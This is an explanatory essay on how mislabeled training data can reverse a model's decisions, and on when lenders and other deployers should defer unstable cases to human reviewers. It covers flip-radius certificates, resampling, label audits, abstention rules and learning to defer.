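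Each training record then gets a score called ambiguity, the share of the m models whose prediction conflicts with the label that the record had in that model's own training data. Suppose that the models are wrong about a person with probability e and the altered label is wrong with probability r, independently. Prediction and label conflict when exactly one of them is wrong, so

ambiguity = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = e + (1 − 2e)r.

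As long as e is below one half, ambiguity rises with r, so among equally difficult cases it ranks labels correctly by how doubtful they are. But it also rises with e, so a high score may mean only that the person is hard to predict. If e is 20% and r is 5%, ambiguity is 23%, and it would still be 20% if the label were certain to be right.

A new loan applicant has no label yet, so a lender can't calculate her ambiguity. The paper instead scores her by disagreement, the share of the m models that contradict the original model's decision. In the toy case, disagreement would be about 2.8%.

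### The clinical experiments

Nagaraj and colleagues used five medical datasets with between 3,456 and 62,916 patients, most of them for predicting death. They treated the recorded outcomes as true and deliberately mislabeled 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive records, leaving the negative records unchanged. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on the resulting data.

At the 5% noise level, 52.2% to 52.7% of the records in each dataset were "susceptible" to regret, meaning that their own label had any chance of being wrong. Errors could only turn positives into negatives, so every record marked negative was susceptible. Only 2% to 3% of labels were actually wrong, and susceptibility does not measure the share of decisions that label errors would reverse. If errors could affect both classes, every record would be susceptible at any noise rate above zero.

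The paper also tests whether ambiguity helps a model decide when to abstain. On a dataset of 15,254 patients with cardiogenic shock, with 20% of the positive labels wrong, a logistic regression abstained on the 40% of test cases with the highest ambiguity. Its selective error was 6.6% lower and its selective regret 5.9% lower than when it abstained on the same number of cases based on its predicted probabilities. However, the ambiguity scores used a noisy label for each test case. A hospital could do the same only if it already had an imperfect record of the outcome it wanted to predict. A lender deciding on a new application has no such record, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work there.

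Disagreement can be calculated without a label, and the paper tests it on 992 laboratory experiments searching for stretches of DNA that regulate genes. Skipping the 20% of experiments with the highest disagreement raised the success rate of the rest by 10.7% compared with skipping experiments by predicted probability. This test is closer to the lender's problem, but the dataset is small and the noise model is unusually detailed. The model uses each experiment's p-value as the chance of a false positive, whereas a mortgage register has no such figure for each label.

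Ambiguity seems better suited to cleaning training data, where every record has a label. When 40% of the positive labels in the shock dataset were wrong, dropping the most ambiguous 20% of the training records reduced the error on new patients by 14.9% compared with dropping records chosen by a baseline method.

### Resampling people instead of labels

Another way to produce alternative models is to leave the labels alone and vary which people are in the training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) do this in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* with the bootstrap, which draws records at random from the training data, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Some people appear several times in a sample, and about 37% don't appear at all. The researchers train one model on each sample and compare the models' decisions about the same person.

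Their measure is self-consistency, the probability that two models trained by the same procedure on different samples agree about a case. If B₀ of B models refuse an applicant and B₁ approve her, the estimate is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

The self-consistency score is the share of pairs of models that agree on a case. With 101 models, a unanimous decision scores 1, a split of 81 to 20 scores 0.68, and a split of 51 to 50 scores just under 0.5, the lowest possible value. A decision can score 1 and still be wrong, because the formula doesn't use the person's true outcome.

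Cooper and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a widely used dataset for predicting whether people in the US justice system will reoffend. They trained 101 random forests, models that combine many decision trees. About half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, so at least 19 of the 101 models gave a different prediction from the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, self-consistency was close to 0.5. If an agency had used just one of these forests, chance would effectively have determined those people's predictions.

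The paper uses the measure to decide when to abstain. All the models vote on a new case, and the ensemble gives the majority decision if self-consistency reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise it abstains. The experiments use a threshold of 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree.

This rule made the remaining decisions much more accurate, but it left many people without a decision. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried double bagging. Bagging means training models on bootstrap samples and letting them vote. In double bagging, each of the 101 voters is itself a bagged group of 51 models. The table gives the results on COMPAS. Ranges span the two racial groups for which the paper reports results.

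| Model | Abstention, single bagging | Abstention, double bagging | Error of individual models | Selective error, single bagging | Selective error, double bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22–23% | 4% | 33% | 28–29% | 31–32% |
| Decision tree | 62–64% | 12–15% | 38–39% | 22–24% | 32–33% |
| Random forest | 54% | 11% | 36–37% | 23–24% | 30–32% |

Double bagging reduces abstention by making the voting procedure more predictable, without adding any evidence about the people concerned. Suppose that 60% of all possible models would refuse an applicant. Two models chosen at random agree about her 52% of the time, so single bagging abstains. But if 51 models vote independently, a majority refuses her about 93% of the time. Two such groups agree about 87% of the time, so her refusal passes the threshold even though the evidence against her is as weak as before.

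The error rates are consistent with this. If double bagging decides all the cases that single bagging decides, the random forests' figures imply that it is wrong in about 40% of the additional ones, which is only slightly better than chance. The cases on which single bagging abstains are difficult. On a dataset for predicting income, individual random forests were wrong in 17% of all cases, but in close to 40% of those on which the single-bagged ensemble abstained.

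Self-consistency also depends heavily on the type of model. On a Taiwanese credit dataset, single bagging abstained on 2% to 3% of people when it used logistic regression and on almost 60% when it used decision trees. Decision trees change a lot when the training data change, so most of their instability reflects the trees more than the borrowers. A lender that sees such high abstention rates should probably try a more stable model before hiring more reviewers.

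Low self-consistency differs from sensitivity to wrong labels. If a branch has wrongly recorded all of its approved self-employed applicants as denied, nearly every bootstrap sample will contain many of these records, so the models will agree on refusing similar applicants, and self-consistency will be high. An applicant with only a few counterparts in the data can have low self-consistency even if all their labels are correct, because her decision may depend on which of them end up in the sample.

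### Models that differ only in their random seed

Neural networks trained on identical data can also disagree, because training starts from random values and processes the examples in a random order. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use this disagreement to choose which cases to pass to an expert. They average the predictions of M models and compute a consistency score:

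score = |average prediction − ½| − average change in prediction under small perturbations.

Each prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, so the first term measures how far the models' average is from the dividing line between yes and no. For the second term, the method slightly shifts the numbers that represent the case inside the model, in many random directions, and measures how far each model's prediction moves. If three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their average is 0.8 and the first term is 0.3. If the shifts move the predictions by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25. A case with a score below a chosen threshold goes to the expert. (One formula in the paper reverses this rule, but the algorithm follows it.)

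The researchers further trained language models for specific tasks. BERT and RoBERTa classified whether two sentences have the same meaning and whether film reviews are positive. T0, a larger model, predicted people's incomes and whether bank customers would open a deposit account, using rows of tabular data written as text. For each combination of model and task, the researchers kept 100 models that differed only in their random seed and had error rates within three percentage points of the best one. They then drew 500 random ensembles of each size and counted missed errors, which are wrong decisions that the system doesn't send to the expert, and unnecessary reviews, which are correct decisions that it does send. The table gives both as percentages of all test cases, calculated from the paper's more detailed breakdown.

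| Model and task | Missed errors, 1 model | Missed errors, 10 models | Unnecessary reviews, 1 model | Unnecessary reviews, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence meaning | 6.8% | 2.9% | 12.4% | 19.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence meaning | 6.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 15.1% |
| BERT, film reviews | 3.2% | 2.1% | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| T0, bank customers | 10.2% | 8.2% | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| T0, income | 8.6% | 6.6% | 15.3% | 17.7% |

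Using ten models reduced missed errors and increased unnecessary reviews in every row. For BERT on sentence meaning, it added nearly two reviews of correct decisions for each missed error it avoided. The ratio was more than three for film reviews and about one for bank customers. Most of the benefit came from the first few models, since three BERT models were enough to reduce missed errors on sentence meaning to 3.6%.

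Some of this improvement may come just from sending more cases to the expert. With BERT, one model sent 20.7% of the sentence pairs and ten models sent 30.6%. A single model with a stricter threshold would also have sent more cases and missed fewer errors, and these figures do not compare it with the ten models at the same number of reviews. They also assume that the expert is always right.

The method can't detect an error that all the models share. Even the average of all 100 models missed errors in 1.7% of the sentence pairs (BERT) and about 5.4% of the bank customers. Wrong training labels are a likely source of shared errors, because every model is trained on the same people and the same labels. This makes the method the least informative of the three about label errors.

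### Worst-case and likely errors compared

A certificate also gives an upper bound on how often random errors reverse a decision. In the toy case the flip radius is 1, so a reversal requires at least two wrong labels. The chance of two or more errors among five labels is 8.1%, so the reversal rate can't exceed 8.1%, and the actual rate is 2.8%. In a larger dataset, if 10,000 labels are each independently wrong with a probability of 1%, the number of wrong labels will almost never exceed 130. A decision with a certificate for 130 flips is therefore nearly certain to survive such errors, and the developer can establish this without retraining.

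A decision that survives random label errors can still reverse if the same number of errors all go in one direction. The crude model with 5,150 approvals among 10,000 labels easily withstands about 200 errors scattered at random. But if all 200 are approvals that should have been denials, the true number of approvals is 4,950 and the decision reverses. An attacker would choose this pattern deliberately, and a biased or badly trained loan officer could produce it unintentionally. Random draws would almost never include it unless the noise model makes errors more likely in one direction.

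Worst-case protection can flag cases that are not at serious risk from ordinary clerical errors. Meyer and colleagues found that 38.7% of mortgage cases were unstable when 1% of labels could change, but many of those decisions would probably stay the same in nearly every random draw with 1% of the labels wrong. A lender that deferred all of them would send reviewers a large number of cases in which only an unlikely combination of errors could change the decision.

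However, resampling people may not flag fewer cases than the worst-case test. The single-bagged random forests abstained on more than half of the people in COMPAS. Each bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the training records, a far bigger disturbance than changing 1% of the labels. The expectation of fewer flagged cases applies to random label errors at the rate the worst-case test allows.

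Retraining works with any type of model, including the logistic regressions and boosted trees that most certificates don't cover. It also takes little computing for models of tabular data. Cooper and colleagues report training several million models in about ten hours of computing. Retraining a large neural network a hundred times takes much more.

Retraining can't provide a guarantee about wrong labels. If 100 draws produce no reversals, the true reversal rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. More draws would narrow this range, but only under the assumed noise model. Banerjee and colleagues prove a probabilistic guarantee for their score, but it concerns whether a small ensemble will score a case about as highly as the full set of models would. If all the models have learned from the same wrong labels, the decision can be wrong even when the guarantee holds.

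The noise model is the hardest part to justify. A lender can estimate how often its staff make clerical errors by checking a sample of entries against the original loan files, but this won't show how often an underwriter would have decided differently or how many denials resulted from bias. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a correct noise model, and suggest assuming a higher error rate when in doubt. That helps if the lender has underestimated the number of errors, but not if it is wrong about which records they affect.

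Both approaches can account for suspected bias. For example, if the lender suspects that some minority applicants were wrongly denied, it can use a certificate that allows only the labels of denied minority applicants to change. With retraining, it can assume a higher error rate for those labels than for the rest. The certificate requires only a limit on how many of the denials could be wrong, whereas retraining requires an estimate of how many are wrong.

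## Choosing which cases the model should not decide

The simplest rule for using flip radii is for the lender to choose k, the largest number of training labels that could be wrong, and let the model decide a case only if the certificate for that case covers at least k flips. The lender defers all other cases.

If at most k recorded labels are wrong, correcting them takes at most k flips. A certificate for k flips proves that no such change reverses the decision, so a model trained on the true labels would have decided the same. The argument also holds for conservative certificates, because they never overstate the flip radius.

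### Deferral can also depend on a few labels

Wrong labels can change who decides a case even when they can't change the model's decision. Suppose k is 1 for the model that follows the majority of the five most similar past applications. An applicant with four refusals and one approval among her neighbours has a flip radius of 1, so the model decides her case and refuses her. If the lender had recorded one of those refusals as an approval, the vote would have been 3–2 and her flip radius zero. The model would still have refused her, but the lender would have sent her case to a reviewer, who might have approved her.

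Her case is certain to stay automated, whichever k labels change, if and only if its flip radius is at least 2k. A radius of 2k is enough because, if k labels changed and k further flips could then reverse the decision, 2k or fewer flips could have reversed it from the start, which the radius rules out. So after any k changes the case still withstands k flips, and the model still decides it.

To see why nothing less will do, suppose that some set of at most 2k flips reverses the decision, and make half of them, which is at most k. Undoing these flips restores the original decision, and making the other half gives the opposite one. Each change takes at most k flips, and one of them must reverse the model's decision on the halfway labels. With those labels, the case therefore fails the test and the lender defers it.

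The first half of this argument assumes an exact certificate. A conservative certificate might fall by more than one when a single label flips, so even a certificate for 2k flips may not be enough. The basic formula for voting among separately trained models avoids this problem because one flip changes at most one vote, which lowers the certified number by at most one.

Raising the threshold from k to 2k doesn't solve the problem, because cases just above any threshold could fall below it. The lender can instead count the automated cases with a flip radius between k and 2k. In these cases, the model's decision is secure, but the applicant's final outcome may not be.

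### How many cases are left

This rule automates exactly the robust cases, so its coverage would equal the robustness rates that Meyer and colleagues published in 2023. The table converts those rates into reviews per 10,000 cases. "Digits" is the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

| Labels that may be wrong | Mortgages: coverage | Mortgages: reviews | Income: coverage | Income: reviews | Digits: coverage | Digits: reviews |
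|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9% | 610 | 91.1% | 890 | 98.3% | 170 |
| 0.25% | 88.1% | 1,190 | 81.4% | 1,860 | 96.3% | 370 |
| 0.5% | 79.4% | 2,060 | 67.8% | 3,220 | 93.1% | 690 |
| 1% | 61.3% | 3,870 | 50.7% | 4,930 | 84.4% | 1,560 |
| 2% | 33.7% | 6,630 | 23.3% | 7,670 | 60.8% | 3,920 |
| 4% | 5.2% | 9,480 | 4.8% | 9,520 | 23.3% | 7,670 |

If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, the reviewers' workload is modest. At 1% it is large, and at 4% the mortgage model leaves so many cases to them that it is practically useless. A lender's own model, trained on fuller data than the public register, might do better or worse.

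The table also shows how much secure routing reduces automation. With k at 1% of the labels, the rule automates 61.3% of mortgage cases, but only 33.7% of all mortgage cases withstand twice as many flips. In the remaining 27.6%, nearly half of the automated cases, flipping some other set of 1% of the labels would have sent the applicant to a reviewer.

The less accurate model can have the higher coverage. The income model matched the recorded labels in 76.5% of cases and the mortgage model in 61.9%, yet the mortgage model has higher coverage in every row.

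In these figures, any label can be wrong in either direction. Narrower assumptions raise coverage. When Meyer and colleagues allowed errors in only one direction and only for one racial or gender group, the robustness rate for mortgages rose by up to 30 percentage points. For labels that are amounts of money, coverage also depends on how large the errors can be. In a version of the income task that predicts exact incomes, Meyer and colleagues counted a prediction as robust if it could not move by more than $2,000. With 2% of the labels possibly wrong, 84.2% of predictions were robust when each label could be off by $4,000, and 3.6% were robust when it could be off by $10,000.

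### Trading accuracy for coverage

A developer can also raise coverage by changing the model. Meyer and colleagues found that in ridge regression, increasing λ, the strength of the penalty on large coefficients, makes decisions more robust but less accurate.

The penalty helps because it shrinks the weights of some labels more than others. If it shrank every label's weight by the same factor, the score and the effect of each flip would shrink together, and no flip radius would change. Suppose the model has a yes-or-no feature for farmers, unrelated to the other features, and m past applicants were farmers. The penalty multiplies the coefficient for farmers by m/(m + λ). With λ at 10, the factor is 0.997 if there were 3,000 farmers and 0.23 if there were three. In the second case, three labels could decide a new farmer's application without the penalty. With it, her score depends more on features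 that she shares with thousands of other people, such as income, but the model largely ignores any real differences between farmers and other applicants.

On the income data, the most accurate model is robust in 50.7% of cases when 1% of the labels may be wrong. The stronger penalty described earlier kept accuracy within 2% of the best, and the interval method alone certified over 60% of cases, so at least that many are robust. This saves more than 900 reviews per 10,000 cases. But the model also makes mistakes on the extra cases it now decides, so the small drop in overall accuracy understates the downside of fewer reviews. A strong enough penalty may produce a model that is very robust but useless because it gives nearly everyone the same answer.

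### Setting k from a label audit

The choice of k matters more than anything else in the rule. In the spam-filter example, k came from the error rate in a small hand-checked sample, which is risky because a small sample can easily have a lower error rate than the full training set.

Suppose a lender checks 500 randomly chosen records against the original loan files and finds five wrong labels, for an estimated error rate of 1%. A cautious lender would instead use an upper confidence limit. The Clopper–Pearson limit, which is 2.1% here, is the highest error rate at which an audit would still have a 5% chance of finding so few errors. Raising the assumed error rate from 1% to about 2% cuts mortgage coverage from 61.3% to 33.7%, which adds 2,760 reviews per 10,000 applications. These extra reviews are due entirely to the small size of the audit.

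The next table gives the limit for several audits, with the mortgage coverage estimated by interpolating between the published rates.

| Wrong labels found | Estimated error rate | Upper 95% limit | Mortgage coverage at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 0% | 0.6% | about 75% |
| 5 of 500 | 1% | 2.1% | about 32% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 1% | 1.3% | about 53% |
| 3 of 159 | 1.9% | 4.8% | about 1% |

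Even if a check of 500 records finds no errors, reviewers must still decide on a quarter of applicants. Checking 5,000 records instead of 500, with the same error rate, would save about 2,100 reviews per 10,000 applications. If checking a label takes as much work as reviewing an application, the reviews saved would offset the 4,500 extra checks after about 21,000 applications.

The last row shows the US examiners' check of large mortgage registers, described earlier. A register passes if a sample of 159 entries has no more than three errors in any one field. A register that barely passed could still have nearly 5% of its decisions wrong, and at that error rate the rule would automate almost nothing. Passing the check is therefore far too weak a basis for choosing a small k.

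An audit also needs a trusted way to check the labels. The loan files can be used to identify clerical errors, but not errors of judgement or bias. A second underwriter can judge the same application again, but a disagreement doesn't show which of the two was wrong. If the lender counted every disagreement as a possible label error, and underwriters disagreed on one application in ten, k would be 10% of the labels, and the mortgage model's coverage is already zero at 6%.

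So an audit against the files gives a defensible k for clerical errors, but only a lower limit on k for errors of all kinds. The lender should say which kind of error its k covers. It can support the claim that no plausible clerical mistake could have changed the decision.

### Weighing errors against reviews

Wrong training labels are only one reason to hold a case back. In selective classification, the general study of models that may decline to answer, models are evaluated by their coverage, the share of cases they answer, and their selective error, the error rate on those cases. The rule based on flip radii does not directly control either measure. When 0.25% of the labels are in doubt, the earlier count of robust but wrong mortgage decisions implies a selective error of at least 29.7%.

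A rule that targets errors needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces this approach to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c. If the probability of repayment is p, the better of the two decisions is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Chow's rule is to abstain when

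min(p, 1 − p) > c.

With c at 0.2, the model decides when p is at most 20% or at least 80%. If the probabilities are right, this rule gives the lowest total expected loss because it picks the option with the lower expected loss in every case.

Lenders' errors usually differ in cost. Suppose that approving someone who defaults costs $10,000, refusing someone who would have repaid costs $2,000, and a review costs $1,000 and always gives the right answer. If the probability of default is q, the expected cost is $10,000 × q for approval and $2,000 × (1 − q) for refusal. Both exceed the cost of a review when q is between 10% and 50%. The lender should approve applicants below that range, refuse those above it and review those inside it.

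Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, work out when deferral is worthwhile for a whole set of cases. With a reviewer who makes no mistakes, the break-even cost of one review is

(cost of errors without deferral − cost of errors with deferral) / share of cases deferred,

where both costs are averages per case.

This formula gives a check on the rule based on flip radii. The digit model is wrong in about 110 of 10,000 cases, and with 1% of the labels in doubt the rule defers 1,560. Even if all 110 errors were among the deferred cases, a perfect reviewer would correct only one decision in every 14 reviews, so deferral would be worthwhile only if preventing one error justified at least 14 reviews. The best possible result is about one correction in every two reviews on the income data and nearly one per review on the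 mortgage data, mostly because the mortgage model makes so many errors. The real figures must be lower, since some errors are among the robust decisions and reviewers also make mistakes.

Mao cites an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) that thresholds on a model's estimated probabilities are generally not the best way to choose abstentions unless the model is already the best possible classifier. For example, if a model gives self-employed applicants a 90% chance of repaying when the true figure is 60%, no reasonable threshold would defer them. Cortes and colleagues propose training a separate function, a rejector, to decide when to abstain. The rejector could learn that the model is often wrong about self-employed people. But a rejector also learns from labels, so if the lender has consistently mislabeled self-employed applicants, the model's decisions about them will look correct.

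### Does the flip radius add anything to confidence?

Unstable cases tend to be close to the decision boundary, where the model's confidence is low. If a simple confidence threshold deferred the same cases, a lender would not need to calculate certificates.

In the basic formula for voting among separately trained models, the number of certified flips depends only on the winner's lead, so a lender that ranks cases by either measure will defer the same people, apart from ties. The certificate adds a guarantee but no new information about which cases are weaker. The rankings can differ when the developer knows how many flips each voting model withstands, as in the method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, because two cases with the same 7–3 vote can then have very different certificates.

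In a linear model, ranking cases by score can differ from ranking them by how many training labels must be flipped to reverse the decision. Suppose two applicants both score 0.6, so a threshold on the score treats them alike. The first applicant's score is the sum of 600 contributions of 0.001 each, and reversing her approval takes 300 flips. The second applicant's score is the sum of three contributions of 0.2 each, so two flips are enough.

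A standard statistical quantity captures much of this difference. The leverage of an applicant with features x is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

which in least-squares regression equals the sum of the squared label weights, z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ². It is high for people who are unlike most past applicants. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m flips can change the score by at most 2√(mh), so reversing a score s takes at least

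s² / (4h)

flips. For the applicants above, this gives at least 150 flips and at least one. The usual standard error of a regression score is proportional to √h. A lender that divides each score by its standard error therefore already has a rough guide to the flip radius, and the exact calculation matters most when the lender wants a guarantee or a list of the labels responsible.

Neither measure can replace the other, because the amount of data affects them differently. Suppose a model follows the majority of comparable past applications, however many there are. One applicant has 10,000 comparable cases, of which 5,100 ended in approval. Reversing her approval takes about 100 flips, but the decision is little better than a coin toss. Another applicant has only five comparable cases, all approved. The model is as confident as it can be, but three flips would reverse its decision. With k at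 10, the rule based on flip radii automates the first decision and defers the second, while Chow's rule does the opposite. A lender concerned about both low confidence and dependence on a few labels should automate a case only if it passes both tests.

Some evidence suggests that confidence misses fragile cases in practice. In the hate-speech experiments described earlier, relabelling a few comments overturned even some highly confident predictions. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives an example in which changing two training labels out of thousands could make a linear classifier label a handwritten zero as a four. These examples don't show how common such cases are. Meyer and colleagues did not compare their unstable cases with those a confidence threshold would have picked out.

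That comparison would be easy to make. With 1% of the mortgage labels in doubt, a researcher could defer the 38.7% of cases that are unstable, and separately the 38.7% with scores closest to zero. The overlap between the two groups would show how much information the flip radius adds, and the selective error of each rule would show whether that information improves accuracy. In the clinical experiments in the previous section, abstaining on ambiguous cases worked slightly better than using predicted probabilities, but the ambiguity measure was based on random label errors and needed a label for the case itself.

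### When a robust decision must also be correct

The rule guarantees only that its decision matches the one a model trained on true labels would make. If that model would be wrong about an applicant, the robust decision is wrong too. The robustly reliable learners of Balcan and colleagues avoid this problem by considering every classifier in a family, such as all linear classifiers, instead of only the one that training chooses.

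For each new applicant, the learner looks at the rules that would approve her and finds the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. It then does the same for the rules that would refuse her. Suppose there are 1,000 past loans, and the best approving rule makes 12 mistakes while the best refusing rule makes 95. The learner approves her and attaches a level of 9.4%, meaning that the approval is correct if no more than 94 records are corrupt.

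The proof assumes that some rule in the family is perfect on the true data. If at most 94 records are corrupt, that rule makes at most 94 mistakes on the recorded data. Every rule that refuses the applicant makes at least 95, so the perfect rule must approve her. The developer can force a training algorithm to approve or refuse her by adding 1,001 copies of her application with the desired label, one more than the number of real records. But the algorithm has to find the rule with the fewest mistakes, and no efficient method does this for linear rules in general. Balcan and colleagues give a faster method for data that follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution.

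If an adversary can corrupt a share η of the training records in any way, the learner can guarantee correct answers on exactly those cases where all rules within a distance of 2η from the true one agree. The distance between two rules is the share of training records on which they differ. The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the routing problem. If a rival rule differs from the true one on a share 2η of the records, the adversary can relabel half of these so that the data fit both rules equally well. In an idealized example with linear rules, nine features and 1% of the data corrupt, the learner can still guarantee correct answers on over 80% of cases.

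Inferring correctness from robustness requires assuming that a perfect rule exists, and this assumption fails badly for mortgages. The linear model disagreed with the recorded decision in 38.1% of test cases. If a perfect linear rule existed, roughly a third or more of the labels would have to be wrong. The assumption is far more reasonable for telling ones from sevens, where the disagreement is 1.1%.

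A more flexible family is more likely to contain a rule that fits the training data perfectly, but it can also make the learner abstain too often. Blum and Saless (2024) point out in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that the learner must abstain whenever two rules fit the training data perfectly but disagree about the new case. A family that can fit any pattern of labels always contains two such rules for a new applicant, so the learner never decides any new case.

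Their solution is to assume that the true rule is not too complex. Under one of their measures, a rule is more complex the closer the applicant is to the nearest person it would treat differently. Suppose that up to two records may be wrong, that the third-nearest refused applicant is 0.5 away, and that the third-nearest approved applicant is 0.2 away. At most two of the three nearest approvals can be errors, so a rule that refuses the new applicant must approve someone within 0.2 of her. A rule that approves her need not refuse anyone closer than 0.5. The learner therefore approves her, which is correct as long as no more than two records are wrong and the true rule gives the same answer for everyone within 0.2 of her.

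That condition is easier to discuss with a loan officer than membership in a family of rules, because it means that applicants within a chosen distance of each other deserve the same decision. Someone still has to choose that distance. Both guarantees also assume that each applicant has a single correct answer, which is false when the label records a chance event such as repayment.

### Wrong labels in the calibration data

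Label errors can also lead a developer to choose the wrong abstention threshold. Developers usually set this confidence threshold with calibration data, a separate set of labeled cases used to count the model's errors. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (July 2026), Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested what happens when some of those labels are wrong.

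They gave 1,172 multiple-choice science questions to Qwen3-4B, a small language model, which answered only when it gave its chosen option a high enough probability. Their procedure picks the lowest probability threshold for which the Clopper–Pearson limit on the error rate is at most 10%. They repeated the experiment with 500 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves, and flipped a share of the calibration labels at random.

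| Calibration labels flipped | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Divisions with more than 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

A correct answer counts as an error when its label is wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model appears to be wrong about 10% of the time, and the upper confidence limit on its error rate is higher still. The procedure can then rarely find an acceptable threshold, so the model declines almost everything. With 10% label noise, the system refused more than nine in ten questions, although almost all the answers it gave were correct.

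Salem and colleagues regard this as a desirable way to fail, because the system becomes more cautious and the error rate stays within the limit. That holds for random flips but may not hold for the systematic errors that a lender has most reason to fear. In the earlier example of a branch that recorded its approved self-employed applicants as denied, the same errors would appear in both the training and calibration data. The calibration labels would then match the model's wrong refusals, so its measured error rate would fall and the procedure would set a more permissive threshold when it should set a stricter one.

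The rule based on flip radii avoids this problem because its threshold k comes from the audit. A lender that also uses a confidence threshold needs accurate calibration labels. Salem and colleagues calibrated on about 586 questions, and a lender could check every label in a set that size against the loan files before auditing a sample of the much larger training set.

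## Sending unstable cases to a human reviewer

Passing an unstable case to a person makes the decision more accurate only if that person is less likely than the model to get it wrong. The rule based on flip radii doesn't check this. It finds decisions that a few labels could reverse, and many of those may be just as difficult for a reviewer.

### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Learning to defer is the study of when a model should hand a case to someone else, given how good that person is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced it with an example from medicine. In its example, a model that screens for skin cancer is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If a doctor is wrong about them even more often, the model should decide those cases itself, however unsure it is.

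Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote down a loss for the model and the reviewer together. Let y be the correct answer for a case with features x, h(x) the model's answer and m the reviewer's. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it does not. If a review costs as much as c(x) errors, the expected loss is

L = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) ],

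where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Each case adds either the model's error or the reviewer's error plus the cost of the review. The loss is therefore lowest when the system defers exactly those cases for which

Pr(m ≠ y | x) + c(x) < Pr(h(x) ≠ y | x).

Suppose an error costs a lender $2,000 and a review costs $100, so c is 0.05. If the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about an applicant, the lender should defer her case only if the reviewer's chance of being wrong is below 25%. Madras and colleagues prove that when the reviewer is equally reliable on every case, deferring is equivalent to abstaining at a fixed cost, as in Chow's rule.

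The system has to learn these probabilities from past cases for which it has the features, the correct answer and the reviewer's decision. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class. The model divides its probability among "approve", "deny" and "defer", and training minimizes

−log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer).

The first term rewards probability placed on the correct answer, and the second rewards probability placed on deferral in cases the reviewer got right. For an applicant who has a 70% chance of repaying and a reviewer who is right 75% of the time, the best outputs are 0.40 for "approve", 0.17 for "deny" and 0.43 for "defer", so the system defers. This version treats reviews as free. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing this training loss gives the same decisions as minimizing the original one, provided the model is flexible enough.

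Training the model and the deferral rule together lets the model specialize. In one example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can only draw a straight line between the classes. A single line fitted to both groups fits neither well, but if the expert takes the larger group, the model can fit the smaller one. However, the model may then do poorly on the cases it hands over, which matters when no reviewer is free. Two-stage methods avoid this by training the model first and then learning only the deferral rule. They also suit a lender that relies on certificates, because learning the deferral rule doesn't change the model's flip radii.

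Madras and colleagues tested the idea using models with extra information as simulated reviewers. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, they made one reviewer unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The system learned to send it fewer young defendants and more older ones, and the combination was more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone. But the reviewer's extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which no judge could know and which is part of the outcome the reviewer was meant to predict. The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn where a reviewer is strong, but it doesn't show how strong real reviewers are.

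### Unstable cases that people also find hard

In an invented example, the rule based on flip radii defers 1,000 cases. The model would have been wrong in 30% of them, and the reviewers are wrong in 25%. The reviews reduce the number of errors from 300 to 250, so it takes 20 reviews to prevent one error. At $100 a review, preventing an error costs $2,000, which is what an error costs the lender in the example above, so the lender only breaks even on the reviews.

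Singh and colleagues add reviewer mistakes to their cost model and find that deferral saves money only when reviewers are wrong in fewer than 18% of cases. That threshold is based on simulated reviewers and depends on the model's assumptions, including that missing a bad case costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Still, deferring to reviewers who are wrong in a quarter of cases would not save money.

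The average can hide a group of cases for which review is very useful. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 files contain something the model can't use, such as a letter explaining a missed payment. Reviewers are wrong in 15% of those cases and nearly 32% of the others.

| Deferred cases | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | Errors prevented | Reviews per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 with a letter | 120 | 60 | 60 | 6.7 |
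| 600 without | 180 | 190 | −10 | – |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 250 | 50 | 20 |

By reviewing only the files with a letter, the lender would prevent more errors with 40% of the work.

This suggests using both rules. The lender first checks whether a decision is stable, and then whether a reviewer would improve it enough to justify the cost.

| | Reviewer better by more than the cost of review | Reviewer not better by that much |
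|---|---|---|
| Stable decision | Send to a reviewer | Let the model decide |
| Unstable decision | Send to a reviewer | Look for another remedy |

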